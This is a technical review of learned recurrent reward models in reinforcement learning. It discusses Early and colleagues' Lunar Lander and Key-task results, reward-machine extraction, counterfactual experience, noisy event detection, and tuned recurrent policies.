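The architectures differed most clearly on Lunar Lander. Agents with all three kinds of LSTM learned to land and collected the full 49 points available on the pad, although those with the return LSTM took much longer. At most 450 steps remained after the pad stage, and in that time agents with the skip LSTM earned about 200 points for hovering, while agents with the other two almost never earned any.

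The reward models' errors would not have predicted this. In Lunar Lander the return LSTM had the lowest return error, at 0.416 against 0.501 for the skip LSTM. The skip LSTM's error on step rewards was barely lower than the memoryless network's (7.365 against 7.484, in units of $10^{-5}$), a gap well within the variation between copies. An average over recorded steps gives little weight to rare moments, and whether the craft learns to take off again may depend on a few of them. It seems unwise to pick a reward model for this design without training a policy on it, at least briefly.

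The Lunar Lander figures also come from a selected group. Some copies of every LSTM architecture got stuck early in training at a return error of about 2.1, close to the memoryless network's 2.297. Early and colleagues focused their evaluation on the better five of the ten copies. They selected these by step-reward error, which requires the true rewards. The stuck copies also stand out by their return error, so a developer with human labels could find and discard them in much the same way.

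### Why a learned state might beat the true one

Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden vectors are easier for a policy to use than the true hidden state, and that some of the reward model's errors are helpful. For Lunar Lander they plotted the learned reward against the craft's position and found three departures from the true rule:

- The upper half of the hover zone pays more than the lower half. A craft that stays high is less likely to drop out of the zone.
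- Positions near the edge of the screen have slightly negative rewards. Crossing the edge ends the episode.
- A funnel of small positive rewards leads from the pad up to the hover zone. Under the true rule the craft gets only the general bonuses there, so the funnel may guide it upwards.

All of this is plausible, and the funnel could explain the difference in hovering. But two features of the experiment could have produced some of the advantage even if the learned vector had no special merit.

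One possible reason the learned vector did better than the true hidden state in Timer and Lunar Lander is scale. The true hidden state is a count that runs up to 100 in Timer and up to 50 in Lunar Lander, while an LSTM's output always lies between −1 and 1. Early and colleagues describe joining the true hidden state to the environment state and mention no rescaling. If the raw count went in next to coordinates between 0 and 1, it would have dominated the network's input early in training. In Key, Charger and Moving, the three tasks where the learned vector did not win, the true hidden state is also small. This is an inference from the task definitions, and nobody has tested it here, but it would be easy to divide the count by its maximum and repeat the runs.

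The other is the origin of the Lunar Lander data. The reward model learned from 9,762 trajectories flown by agents that had trained on the true reward and hidden state. If successful flights tend to pass through certain positions on the way up, a model that has to explain high returns may assign some reward to those positions, and that would produce a funnel. The agents using the skip LSTM would then have benefited from the experience of earlier agents, which the comparison group had to do without. (At 800 episodes per run, 12,000 trajectories amount to 15 complete training runs.)

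The experiment did not train agents on the true reward with the learned hidden vector, or on the learned reward with the true hidden state, so it can't separate the effect of the state from that of the reward. It also didn't include a recurrent policy trained on the same learned rewards. Such a policy might have benefited from the funnel just as much.

### Errors in the vector, and noisy labels

Early and colleagues also ran trajectories they had written by hand through the trained models. The skip LSTM's hidden vector usually moved as it should. In Charger, for example, it followed an agent in and out of the charging zone. But it went wrong on one trajectory in the Key task, in which the agent entered the treasure zone without the key and stayed there until the end, for a true return of 0. The hidden vector started in the region for "no key, in treasure" but drifted into the region for "key,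 in treasure", where the model assigns a reward.

They suspect that their data caused the error. They had made sure that many trajectories visited the treasure with the key, but had set no quota for visits without it. Long stays in the treasure were therefore correlated with having the key, and the model could learn to treat a long stay as a sign of having it. They suggest adding a fourth outcome to the screening, treasure without key. The error affects an augmented policy in two ways, because the same drifting vector determines the reward and indicates to the policy that it has the key.

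The more general cause is that, as the policy improves, its trajectories move further from those on which the reward model learned to update the hidden vector. A good agent in the Key task spends 90 steps in the treasure zone, for example, which a random walk hardly ever does. Early and colleagues did at most one round of reward modelling, so they never labelled the trained policy's trajectories and used them to train the reward model further. They name repeated rounds as future work.

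To imitate unreliable judges, they swapped the labels of up to half of the trajectories and retrained the reward models on each navigation task. The skip LSTM remained the most accurate in most cases. Except for the step reward in Timer, where positive and negative rewards mix, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before it did as badly as the memoryless network did with clean ones. This is encouraging, but they tested only the reward models, not agents trained on noisy labels, so the harm to a policy that relies on the hidden vector is unknown. Random swaps are also less harmful than people's mistakes, which tend to go in the same direction.

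If people have consistent biases, a good reward model will learn them and represent them in its hidden vector. Early and colleagues give the example of a holiday-planning agent trained on star ratings. Customers give heavy weight to the best moments and the end of a trip, so an agent that maximises ratings might spend the budget on those and neglect the rest. They leave open whether the agent should do this. An augmented policy could use the hidden vector to track how the trip rates on the customer's skewed measure at every point, and plan around it.

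### Later work

Later papers use parts of this design. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) trains a gated recurrent unit to recognise unsafe trajectories. The unit starts from a vector of zeros and updates it from the current state, the action and the old vector, which is exactly the form of $\delta$. The training labels are "safe" or "unsafe", which are much easier for a person to supply than a numerical return. The wrapper above would work with such a network almost unchanged. The paper also mentions that, with learned memory, developers can respond to a newly discovered unsafe pattern by adding labelled examples and updating the model, without always having to redefine the state by hand.

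There is evidence from human judgements for the recurrent reward model, but not for passing its hidden vector to the policy. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two short segments of behaviour they preferred, and trained three reward models on the answers: a memoryless one, an LSTM in the style of Early and colleagues, and their own Transformer. They then used each model to label recorded steps with rewards, and trained policies on the labelled recordings. The LSTM led to higher average scores than the memoryless model in a set of maze tasks (24.29 against 20.16) and in simulated walking and hopping (70.98 against 62.43), but a lower one on robot-arm tasks (68.69 against 72.81). The Transformer led to the highest average in all three, with 49.35, 83.72 and 74.66 respectively.

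A recurrent reward model trained on human preferences can help or hurt, even though it clearly succeeded with oracle labels. In this procedure the policy receives the reward model's rewards but not its hidden state, so some of the LSTM's weakness might come from policies that could not tell why the reward changed. But the Transformer's policies also lacked the hidden state and did well, which suggests that the quality of the reward mattered more in these tasks than access to the hidden state.

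*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023), which uses no human labels, adds a reward for simple, compressible sequences of actions, so the reward depends on what the agent did earlier. The agents learned to earn it without any memory, and adding a gated recurrent unit's summary of past actions to their state made only minor differences in three tasks. A non-Markovian reward therefore doesn't always cause a memoryless policy much trouble. A preference for simple sequences may favour much the same habits whatever came before, whereas in the Key task the missing bit reverses the right action in the middle of the square.

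*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions two related designs. Abramson and colleagues (2022) gave both the policy and the reward model a memory. The survey also proposes learning a single recurrent summary of the environment in which the rewards are Markovian, and reports no known work on this with human feedback at the time. A policy could read that summary directly, so there would be no need to choose between the policy's memory and the reward model's.

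### Practical choices

Early and colleagues used a hidden vector with two entries because they knew two were enough for their tasks and because two are easy to plot. A developer with human labels doesn't know the right number. One approach is to increase the size only until the error on held-out labels stops falling, because the policy must learn to ignore every entry that is irrelevant to the reward. Giving the policy the LSTM's cell vector as well doubles the number of extra inputs.

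The entries of an LSTM's cell vector can grow much larger than those of its output, so it makes sense to rescale them using their range on the training trajectories. The wrapper also needs to scale the reward model's inputs the same way as in training. Early and colleagues standardised the inputs in the navigation tasks, but for Lunar Lander they mapped each input onto the range from −0.5 to 0.5 because a few extreme rotations distorted the averages.

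A developer who shrinks the labels to train the reward model should scale the predicted rewards back up before training the policy. For Lunar Lander, the labels were divided by 100 to keep the reward model's training stable, which turns a reward of 1 into 0.01. Soft Actor-Critic adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward, and at the fixed weight of 0.2 used in these experiments, the bonus could easily outweigh rewards this small.

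**Dropout** randomly switches off parts of a network during training to make it more robust. Early and colleagues used it at a rate of 10% in the navigation tasks. It has to be off in the wrapper, because otherwise the same history gives a different hidden vector each time, and an error at one step carries into all the later ones.

**Length of the training segments.** If people judge short clips, the reward model is trained only on runs that start from $h_0$ and last one clip. In the wrapper it runs for a whole episode, which may be many times as long, so the vector may reach values that never occurred in training. Restarting the model on a sliding window of recent steps avoids this but discards earlier events. With a 30-step window in the Key task, the visit to the key zone is lost after 30 steps and the reward stops. The vector for one window is also not enough to compute the vector for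 the next, so the pair is no longer a Markov state. Longer clips are the better solution if judges will tolerate them.

**Parallel environments.** Many developers run dozens of copies of the environment at once to save time. Each copy needs its own hidden vector, and when a copy's episode ends, the wrapper must reset only that copy's vector.

Replaying a few recorded trajectories through the wrapper and checking the total rewards catches most of these mistakes. For each trajectory, the rewards the wrapper returns should add up, to within rounding error, to the return that the reward model predicts when it processes the whole trajectory at once. If they don't, the usual causes are a missed reset, active dropout, mismatched scaling or an update that uses the wrong state. This test does not check which vector reaches the policy. Printing the observations around an event whose timing is known,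 such as the step on which the agent picks up the key, helps check that.

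## Feeding an extracted automaton state instead

A person can read and check the whole automaton, which is an advantage over the hidden vector. For the Key task, the automaton has only two states. The developer can extract it from the trained reward model or learn it directly from recorded trajectories.

### From hidden vectors to a machine

Researchers have extracted automata from recurrent networks since the 1990s, mostly from networks that classify strings of symbols. A reward model outputs a number at every step and often has continuous inputs, but the usual recipe needs only small changes:

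1. Run the frozen reward model on many trajectories. For each step, save the hidden vector before and after the update, the model's inputs and the predicted reward.
2. Translate the inputs into a few events. For the Key task these could be "key zone", "treasure zone" and "elsewhere".
3. Cluster the hidden vectors, for example with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres so that each vector lies close to one of them. It is safer to start with too many clusters, because step 5 can merge them but cannot split them.
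4. For each cluster and event, find the cluster in which the next vector most often falls, and average the predicted rewards.
5. Merge clusters that behave alike.
6. Run the resulting machine on held-out trajectories and compare it with the network.

Suppose step 3 produces four clusters for the Key task. A and B are for agents without the key that started on the left and on the right, and C and D are for the same agents with the key. The merging procedure first groups clusters by their rewards. A and B give no reward for any event, while C and D give a reward of about 1 in the treasure zone, so the groups are {A, B} and {C, D}. The procedure then splits any group whose members move to different groups after the same event. The key zone moves A to C and B to D, but C and D are in the same group, and no other event splits either group. The procedure therefore stops with two states, and the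 policy's input no longer includes the starting position.

In the last step, the machine should run from the start of each trajectory without being reset to the network's own cluster. Resetting it after every step would hide how errors accumulate. If the machine has a 1% error rate per step and cannot recover from an error, its chance of still being right after 100 steps is only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The test should also include trajectories from a trained policy, since these differ from the ones that produced the clusters.

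When the machine and the network disagree, the machine isn't always wrong. In Early and colleagues' best network, the hidden vector drifted from "no key" to "key" during a long stay in the treasure zone. The vector remains in the "no key" cluster for most steps of such a stay, so the majority count in step 4 would probably leave the drift out, and the machine would then be closer to the true rule than the network. But the same count can just as easily drop a rare but correct transition, so a person has to look at the disagreements.

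The developer also has to decide where the rewards come from. If the network still computes them while the policy receives the machine's state, the reward can change for reasons missing from the policy's input when the two disagree. Giving an average reward for each event avoids this but loses detail, such as the funnel of small rewards that may have guided the craft in Lunar Lander. The general form of reward machine in Toro Icarte and colleagues' paper allows a compromise, because each state outputs a reward function instead of a number. State $u$ could output $R(s, a, c_u)$, where $c_u$ is the centre of its cluster. The reward then still varies with position, and the only memory it depends on is the machine's state, which the policy receives.

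### Learning the machine from traces

A developer can also skip the hidden vectors and search for the smallest machine that reproduces a set of traces, which are sequences of events with a reward for each. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, hand this search to a constraint solver. The solver chooses the transitions and the mean reward $o_{u,\ell}$ that state $u$ pays for event $\ell$. Whenever a trace shows reward $r$ for that event in that state, the choice must satisfy

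$$|o_{u,\ell} - r| \le \varepsilon,$$

where ε is a known bound on the noise in the rewards. The search starts with one state and adds another each time the solver finds no solution.

On the Key task, two traces are enough to rule out a one-state machine. In the first, the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and gets a reward of 0. In the second, it visits the key zone first and then gets 1 for the treasure. A one-state machine assigns a single value to "treasure zone", and if ε is below 0.5, no value is within ε of both 0 and 1. With two states, the solver finds a machine that fits both traces.

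The tolerance matters because earlier methods required an exact match. With noisy rewards, the same events can earn 0.95 in one episode and 1.02 in the next, and no deterministic machine reproduces both. If the event sequences differ slightly, an exact learner can add states to fit the noise. Corazza and colleagues tested this on a grid world in which an agent fetches equipment, mines ore and sells it at a fluctuating price. An exact learner kept inferring larger machines until it ran out of time, while their method reached the best policy. A third method replayed each surprising trajectory 20 times to average out the noise, but learned more slowly. In a farming task, where the same trajectory seldom recurs, it stalled because it needed five repeats. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

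Their result is a stochastic reward machine, whose transitions give rewards drawn from probability distributions. Two such machines lead to the same optimal policy if their average rewards are equal after every sequence of events, so the learner doesn't have to recover the full distributions.

Human judgements contain less information than these traces. A rating of a whole trajectory constrains only the sum of the machine's rewards along it, and a preference between two trajectories constrains only which sum is larger. A developer could write either as a constraint for the same kind of solver, but many more machines would satisfy these constraints, and one mistaken preference could rule out the correct machine. Soft constraints, a few of which the solver may violate for a penalty, would limit the effect of mistakes but wouldn't supply the missing information.

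Alternatively, the trained reward model can label the traces, since it outputs a reward for every step and its small errors can pass for noise. Large errors cannot. If a long stay in the treasure zone eventually earns a reward without the key, the solver has to add states that count the steps of the stay. Learning from traces would thus reproduce the drift that a majority count over clusters would probably hide. (Corazza and colleagues tested only simulated noise, so this use of their method is an extrapolation.)

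A trained reward model can also be queried on sequences that nobody has recorded. This suits L*-style algorithms, which build an automaton by querying chosen sequences and then checking a conjecture. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) list such methods alongside those that learn from labelled data and those that learn the reward machine and the policy together, and note that such work usually relies on a predefined labelling function.

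Shehab and colleagues' own method learns the labelling function as well, from an expert's behaviour instead of rewards. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. The two agents at (0.5, 0.5) in the Key task are an example, since one goes up and the other down. Shehab and colleagues prove that it is enough to know the expert's behaviour after all histories of up to $|S| \cdot u_{\max}^2$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For a Key task on a ten-by-ten grid with two machine states, that is 400 steps, four times the length of an episode. Shorter histories may be enough in practice, but the method needs a finite set of environment states and an expert who already solves the task.

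### One transition replayed from every state

The policy usually receives the automaton state as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the current state's entry and 0 in every other. In the Key task, the policy's input is $(x, y, 1, 0)$ before the agent has the key and $(x, y, 0, 1)$ afterwards. The learner can use one value function for all automaton states or a separate one for each.

Because the list of states is short, the learner can also work out what the same step would have earned with a different history. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this counterfactual experience. After an agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$, the learner stores one experience for every automaton state $\bar{u}$:

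$$(s, \bar{u}, a, \bar{r}, s', \bar{u}'),$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\bar{u}'$ are the reward and the next state that the machine produces from $\bar{u}$.

Suppose an agent without the key is at (0.5, 0.8), inside the treasure zone, and chooses "stay". To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the noise and give the learner a table of values that all start at 0. Each update moves a value a tenth of the way toward its target, and γ is 0.99.

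| Automaton state | Reward | Next state | Target | New value of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$, the actual one | 0 | $u_0$ | 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| $u_1$, counterfactual | 1 | $u_1$ | 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1 | 0.1 |

If the agent stays for another step, the target in the second row becomes 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 1.099 and the value rises to about 0.2. The agent has earned no reward, but the value estimates now favor being in the treasure zone with the key. As the agent moves in and out of the zone, this value spreads to the positions around it. By the time the agent picks up the key, the learned values may already guide it to the treasure. Without the replay, learning about the treasure could start only after an agent had brought the key there.

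The replay is valid only if the automaton state does not affect the environment, so that the agent would have moved from $s$ to $s'$ whatever its history. Early and colleagues' formulation guarantees this. The algorithm must also be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. Deep Q-networks and Soft Actor-Critic qualify, but Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) does not. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with counterfactual experience still converges to an optimal policy if it tries every action in every joint state infinitely often.

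An earlier version of their method has a separate value function for each automaton state and updates all of them after every step. When the values are stored in a table, the two versions are identical. With neural networks, the later version's single value function is much simpler to implement and did slightly better in their experiments. They also describe a hierarchical method that trains a separate policy for each transition between automaton states. It can learn quickly but is short-sighted, because a policy trained only to reach the key gets no extra reward for entering the key zone on the side nearer the treasure.

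In principle, a developer could do the same with hidden vectors by feeding substitutes through δ. But the possible vectors don't form a short list, and one taken from another trajectory may be impossible for an agent at this position. With either kind of state, the policy also trains on rewards for histories that no recorded trajectory contains, so a mistake in the machine can affect the policy before any agent encounters it.

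### Where a short list is not enough

If the Charger task has fewer automaton states than its 51 levels of charge, no deterministic rule on those states can track the charge. Suppose clustering puts ten neighbouring levels into each state. A step in the charging zone then moves to the next state from only one of the ten levels and stays in the same state from the other nine. If the data cover the levels evenly, the majority count makes every such transition a loop, and the extracted machine never leaves its first state, however long the agent charges.

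A machine with all 51 states is exact, but counterfactual experience multiplies the stored data by 51. The one-hot vector also omits the order of the levels, so a network has to learn from examples that 0.50 and 0.52 require almost the same behaviour. It could generalise between them more easily if it received the charge as a number. Early and colleagues could recover the charge from their network's hidden vector, which favours passing on that vector in Charger.

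A fixed episode length limits how high a count can go, so a finite automaton can track even a count that would otherwise be unbounded. If the count rises by at most one per step, tracking it through a 100-step episode takes at most 101 states, and this maximum grows with episode length.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) handles tasks that need a longer memory by giving the machine a stack, a list that it can extend and shorten only at the top. In one task, the agent must find a treasure in a maze and walk back the same way. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in and removes it on the way out. A path of 20 moves in four directions has $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, possible stacks, but the top symbol alone is enough to choose the next step back.

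Varricchione and colleagues trained one agent that received only the top symbol and another that received the full stack. The first learned the task in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells, but the second learned it only in the 5×5 maze. Both had all the information they needed, so the extra symbols only gave the second agent more situations to learn about. These agents used tables of values, which cannot generalise between similar stacks, so extra inputs may hurt a neural network much less.

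A stack doesn't solve the problem in Charger, because the reward from a pushdown machine depends on its state, the event and the top symbol, and the same top symbol can appear at different stack heights. Counting reward automata, an older extension with numerical counters, suit that task better.

### Errors in event detection

Even a correct machine can end up in the wrong state if it receives wrong events. Suppose a camera-based detector for the key zone raises a false alarm on 1% of the steps an agent spends elsewhere. No transition leads back from "has the key", so the machine can't undo a false alarm. If the alarms are independent, about 40% of agents that never touch the key are in the wrong state after 50 steps.

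The obvious remedy is to replace the single label with a belief, which assigns a probability to each automaton state. The policy's input keeps the same shape, but might be (0.6, 0.4) instead of (1, 0). *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen et al., 2022) and *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) compare three ways to estimate the state. The second paper extends the first, so they are not independent evidence.

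The simplest way is to accept the detector's most likely answer at each step and run the machine on it. The second method updates a belief with the detector's probabilities and treats the errors at different steps as independent:

$$b_t(u) = \sum_{u',\,\ell} b_{t-1}(u')\, p_t(\ell)\, \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u', \ell) = u],$$

where $b_t(u)$ is the probability of state $u$, $p_t(\ell)$ is the detector's probability for event $\ell$, and $\delta_u$ is the machine's transition function. The third method trains a recurrent network to predict the automaton state from the whole history of observations and actions, with the true states as training labels.

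Independence is a bad assumption when the detector repeats its mistakes. In a mining task, an agent must bring gold to a depot but can't tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose it digs at a spot where the detector gives a 30% chance of gold. The independent update raises the belief that it has gold to 51% after a second dig there and to $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$ digs. The correct belief remains 30%, because either every dig at that spot yields gold or none does. Agents that used the independent update did dig in the same place repeatedly.

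### Three tasks with uncertain events

The 2022 study also has two tasks with image observations on a small grid. In Traffic Light, the agent drives through an intersection to collect a package and then returns home. It earns 1 for the package and 1 for getting home, but the second reward becomes −1 if it has run a red light. The agent sees only what is in front of it, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection. In Kitchen, the agent must make sure three chores are done before it leaves. Each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, but the agent can't see which chores are done until it enters the kitchen.

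Li and colleagues trained policies with PPO for 25 million steps in Traffic Light and 10 million in Kitchen, and averaged eight runs. They report the returns as learning curves. The network that predicts the automaton state led to policies about as good as those that received the true state, in both tasks. The other two methods failed on one task each:

- Agents that accepted the most likely answer reversed through the intersection, often at red. The light is red less than half the time, so the estimated state was always "no violation".
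- Agents with the independent update wandered around outside the kitchen. Each step there added another supposedly independent 1/3 chance that a chore was done, until the belief that all were done came close to certainty.

All of these agents trained on the true rewards, so the failures came from the state estimate. This suggests that a misleading state can lead to a bad policy even when the reward is right. If an extracted machine had also computed the rewards from the same wrong state, training might have reinforced the behaviour.

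The 2024 study added a task in which a robot car must touch a pillar of a named colour, and all three methods learned good policies for it. The detector's output was uncertain mainly at the edge of a pillar's range, and the agents could resolve this by driving closer. The researchers also tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as an event detector for Traffic Light without training it on the task. On recorded trajectories, the first two methods estimated the state nearly as well with GPT-4o as with a purpose-built detector.

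Recurrent PPO, which received no estimate of the automaton state, is the most relevant comparison for choosing between a supplied state and a policy's own memory. It did poorly in both of the 2022 tasks and made little progress in any of the three image and robot tasks of 2024. However, the state predictor learned from true automaton states, which recurrent PPO never received, so this is not a clean test of recurrent policies. In 2024, these state labels covered 2,000 episodes per task (between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps) before policy training began.

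The recurrent policies also trained with gradients that reached back only four steps, which makes it hard to learn to remember a red light until the agent gets home. The state predictors had the same limit in the 2022 tasks, but they were trained on the correct answer at every step, so they only had to learn to carry it over to the next. In the 2024 image and robot tasks, the policies that received a belief were recurrent too, so their advantage over recurrent PPO came from the predicted state and the labels used to train the predictor.

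## Training a recurrent policy to infer the state itself

Li and colleagues' recurrent agents are a poor guide to what a recurrent policy can do because of their four-step limit. In principle, such a policy can compute the reward model's hidden vector from its own inputs. Whether it learns to do so in training depends partly on engineering and partly on which rewards the agent encounters before its memory becomes useful.

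### The procedure

The reward model sits in the same wrapper as for an augmented policy. The wrapper's code changes in one respect: `reset` and `step` return `s` where they used to return `join(s, h)`. Training then goes as follows:

1. At step $t$ the policy updates its memory, $m_t = f(m_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$, and chooses $a_t$ from $m_t$ and $o_t$. In the Key task, $o_t$ is the agent's position.
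2. The wrapper returns the next observation and the learned reward.
3. The replay buffer stores episodes in order, since a single transition no longer contains everything an update needs.
4. An update draws a stretch of consecutive steps, runs the network over it, and compares the network's value estimates with their targets. The gradient of each error flows back through all the earlier memory updates in the stretch, which is why the method has the name backpropagation through time.

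The number of steps in a stretch is the context length. If the stretch starts in the middle of an episode, the memory needs a starting value, and a value saved in the buffer would come from an older version of the network. A common shortcut is to start from zeros, but this can do harm in the Key task. Suppose an agent leaves the key zone for good at step 10 and spends the rest of its 100 steps in or near the treasure zone. With a context length of 64, there are 37 possible stretches, and only 11 include the visit to the key zone. The other 70% contain rewards at the treasure but no visit to the key zone. The simplest fix is a context length that covers the whole episode.

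After training, the recurrent policy runs without the reward model, while an augmented policy still needs it to supply part of its input.

Developers sometimes avoid recurrence by stacking the last few observations into one input. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) points out that a stack captures only what happened within its fixed window. The paper also mentions two drawbacks of recurrent networks, which have to process the steps one after another and fit everything they remember into a fixed-size memory.

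### What the memory has to discover

At the start of training on the Key task, the memory stores nothing useful. Training has to produce two things that are useful only together: a memory that changes value in one rectangle of the square and then keeps that value, and a policy that goes up or down in the middle depending on it.

Let $L_t$ be the error at a step $t$ in the treasure zone, and let $j$ be the step on which the agent picked up the key. The gradient that reaches the memory at step $j$ is

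$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial m_j} = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial m_t}\,\frac{\partial m_t}{\partial m_{t-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial m_{j+1}}{\partial m_j}.$$

The later factors usually shrink the gradient. For a single entry of a gated recurrent unit, each factor is roughly 1 minus the gate, if we ignore indirect routes through other entries. With gates at 0.5, a direct four-step climb from the key zone to the treasure leaves 6% of the gradient, while 30 steps of wandering leave about a billionth. Gates of 0.05 would still leave a fifth after 30 steps, but the network has to learn to keep them that low, so early in training it learns mostly from quick trips.

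The first factor is the more basic problem, because it pushes the memory consistently in one direction only if the targets depend on the key. Until some agent reaches the treasure with the key, every reward in the buffer is 0 (if the reward model is accurate), so the correct value of every position is 0 with or without the key. A network that ignores the key fits these data perfectly. Random initial weights make the network's estimates depend on the past, but training on these data only removes that dependence.

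Remembering the key reduces the error only once the buffer contains visits to the treasure both with and without the key. If the agent had the key on every visit so far, every visit was rewarded, and position alone is enough to predict the reward.

An augmented policy also has to find its first reward by chance. But its input already distinguishes reaching the treasure with the key from reaching it without the key, so one rewarded visit is enough to start raising its estimate for "treasure with the key".

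### Tuned recurrent agents

For years, researchers who proposed specialised methods for partially observable tasks used recurrent agents as a baseline and reported that they did poorly. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, argued that the fault lay in the implementations. They tuned a recurrent agent and ran it on the specialised methods' own benchmarks, 21 environments in all. Some hid a simulated robot's velocities or positions, others hid the goal or the friction of the ground, and two delayed the reward. The recurrent agent did at least as well as the specialised method in 18 of the 21. (The abstract puts it more strongly, claiming that the agent learned faster and ended higher in those 18.)

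One environment, Key-to-Door, closely resembles the Key task. In the first phase of an episode, the agent can pick up a key for no reward. In the second, it collects apples for small rewards. In the third, it can open a door for a bonus, but only if it took the key, which it can no longer see. The recurrent agent received only the current image at each step, and its context covered the full episode. After 4 million steps, it opened the door in 99.6% of episodes. In Delayed-Catch, where the only reward comes at the end of about 280 steps, it scored 39.8 out of 40. On both tasks it needed about a hundredth as much experience as the specialised method.

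These results show that a recurrent policy can learn to remember a key even when the reward arrives much later. They don't show how it would perform with a learned reward, because the environments computed the true one. Key-to-Door is also easier than the Key task in one respect, because its phases advance automatically and an agent with the key ends up near the door without having to find it.

Ni and colleagues also changed one design choice at a time.

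**Separate encoders.** Agents of this type have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their value. The two can share one recurrent network or have one each. Sharing failed on both of the simple tasks used for the test. The gradients from the critic's errors were of a very different size from the actor's and may have drowned them out. Separate networks avoid this, at the price of learning everything twice: in the Key task, the critic has to discover the key first, and the actor then has to discover it again from the critic's estimates. (A developer could instead give the critic the reward-model state, since only training uses the critic.)

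The best context length depended on the task. Shortening it from 64 steps to 5 raised the return on a walking robot with hidden positions from 121.4 to 264.3. On a task with a hidden target speed, lengthening it from 64 to 400 gave a modest improvement. Ni and colleagues suggest starting with a medium length. For a reward model with a long memory, that length needs a lower limit, because gradients from the treasure can't teach the policy about a key that lies outside the context.

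Off-policy algorithms generally worked better than on-policy ones such as PPO, with some exceptions. The choice of off-policy algorithm also mattered. On a four-legged robot with hidden velocities, switching from TD3 to the closely related Soft Actor-Critic raised the return from 310.7 to 2,123.5. Using a long short-term memory network instead of a gated recurrent unit made little difference overall.

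The gains quoted here come from the environments where each change made the largest difference, so typical gains are smaller. In the headline comparison, Ni and colleagues picked the best variant for each benchmark using the same four runs per environment that they report, while the specialised methods kept their published settings. Some of their method's advantage therefore probably comes from tuning.

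In many environments, Ni and colleagues also trained an "oracle" agent that received the true hidden state, and it often did worse than the recurrent agent. They attribute this to settings chosen for the recurrent agent, and expect a tuned oracle to outperform the recurrent one. If they are right, anyone comparing an augmented policy with a recurrent one has to tune both, because otherwise any difference may come from the settings.

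Recurrent training was also slower. On a running robot with varying physics, the recurrent agent needed fewer steps, but a million steps took 7 hours, compared with 0.4 hours for the memoryless specialised method. This difference may or may not matter with human labels, because labelling is often the expensive part and training the policy uses only computer time.

### Past rewards as an input

The fourth choice was what the policy receives as input. On a walking robot with hidden velocities, adding past rewards to past observations and actions raised the return from 981.6 to 1,345.0. This is a 37% gain, though Ni and colleagues describe it as up to 30%. They suggest that the rewards reveal the robot's speed, which the observations leave out.

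With a non-Markovian reward, past rewards can directly reveal something about the hidden state. In Charger, a single reward in the treasure zone reveals the charge level. In the Key task, a reward of 0 at the treasure means that the agent has no key. In the earlier example, the agent is at (0.5, 0.5) at step 40, without the key and with no memory of whether it has one. It can go up to the treasure to find out. It arrives at step 42, waits one step for the reward, gets 0, and goes down for the key. If we ignore the noise, it is back at the treasure at step 51 and collects 49 rewards, compared with 54 for an agent that knew from the start that it had no key. The agent still has to remember on the way back up that it has fetched the key, but forgetting the key no longer ruins the episode.

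The learned reward is available during training, but afterward only the reward model can produce it, so a developer who deploys a policy that reads past rewards must also run the reward model, and maintain its hidden vector, whenever the policy acts. Such a policy no longer has the independence from the reward model that distinguished it from an augmented policy. If the developer removes the reward model and feeds in zeros, the policy may respond to them as if they were real rewards. In the Key task, it would then leave every treasure as if it had no key.

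Retraining the reward model also changes the policy's input, even if the policy's weights stay the same. Since learned rewards depend on the hidden vector, they carry some of its errors into the policy.

The measured gain gives little reason to accept these drawbacks. It was measured with hidden velocities and true rewards, and Ni and colleagues' agent succeeded on Key-to-Door without reading past rewards. A sensible order is to train on observations and past actions first, and add rewards only if that fails.

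### Rewards that teach the memory

More frequent rewards might help a recurrent policy that learns nothing about the key until it has earned rewards at the treasure. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested this by combining different memory networks with different rewards.

Their most demanding task is MysteryPath. An agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path, which changes every episode. It sees its own position and the goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start, and the path stays where it was, so an agent that remembers its safe steps can get a little further each time. An episode lasts at most 128 steps. The researchers wrote four rewards:

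- *Sparse* gives 1 for reaching the goal.
- *Aligned* gives 0.1 for each step of new progress along the path.
- *Distractor* gives a tiny amount, about 0.0008, for re-entering a known tile.
- *Penalty* gives 1 for the goal and takes away about 0.008 for each step off the path.

The experiment compared six networks, all trained with recurrent PPO for 20 million steps: a memoryless network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a long short-term memory network (LSTM), and the newer Mamba-2, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, whose memories follow simpler, nearly linear update rules. Some agents also received an exploration bonus, an extra reward during training for seeing something new. The bonus in the table, E3B, rewards observations unlike those earlier in the same episode. The figures are success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

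| Network | Sparse | Sparse with E3B | Aligned | Distractor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
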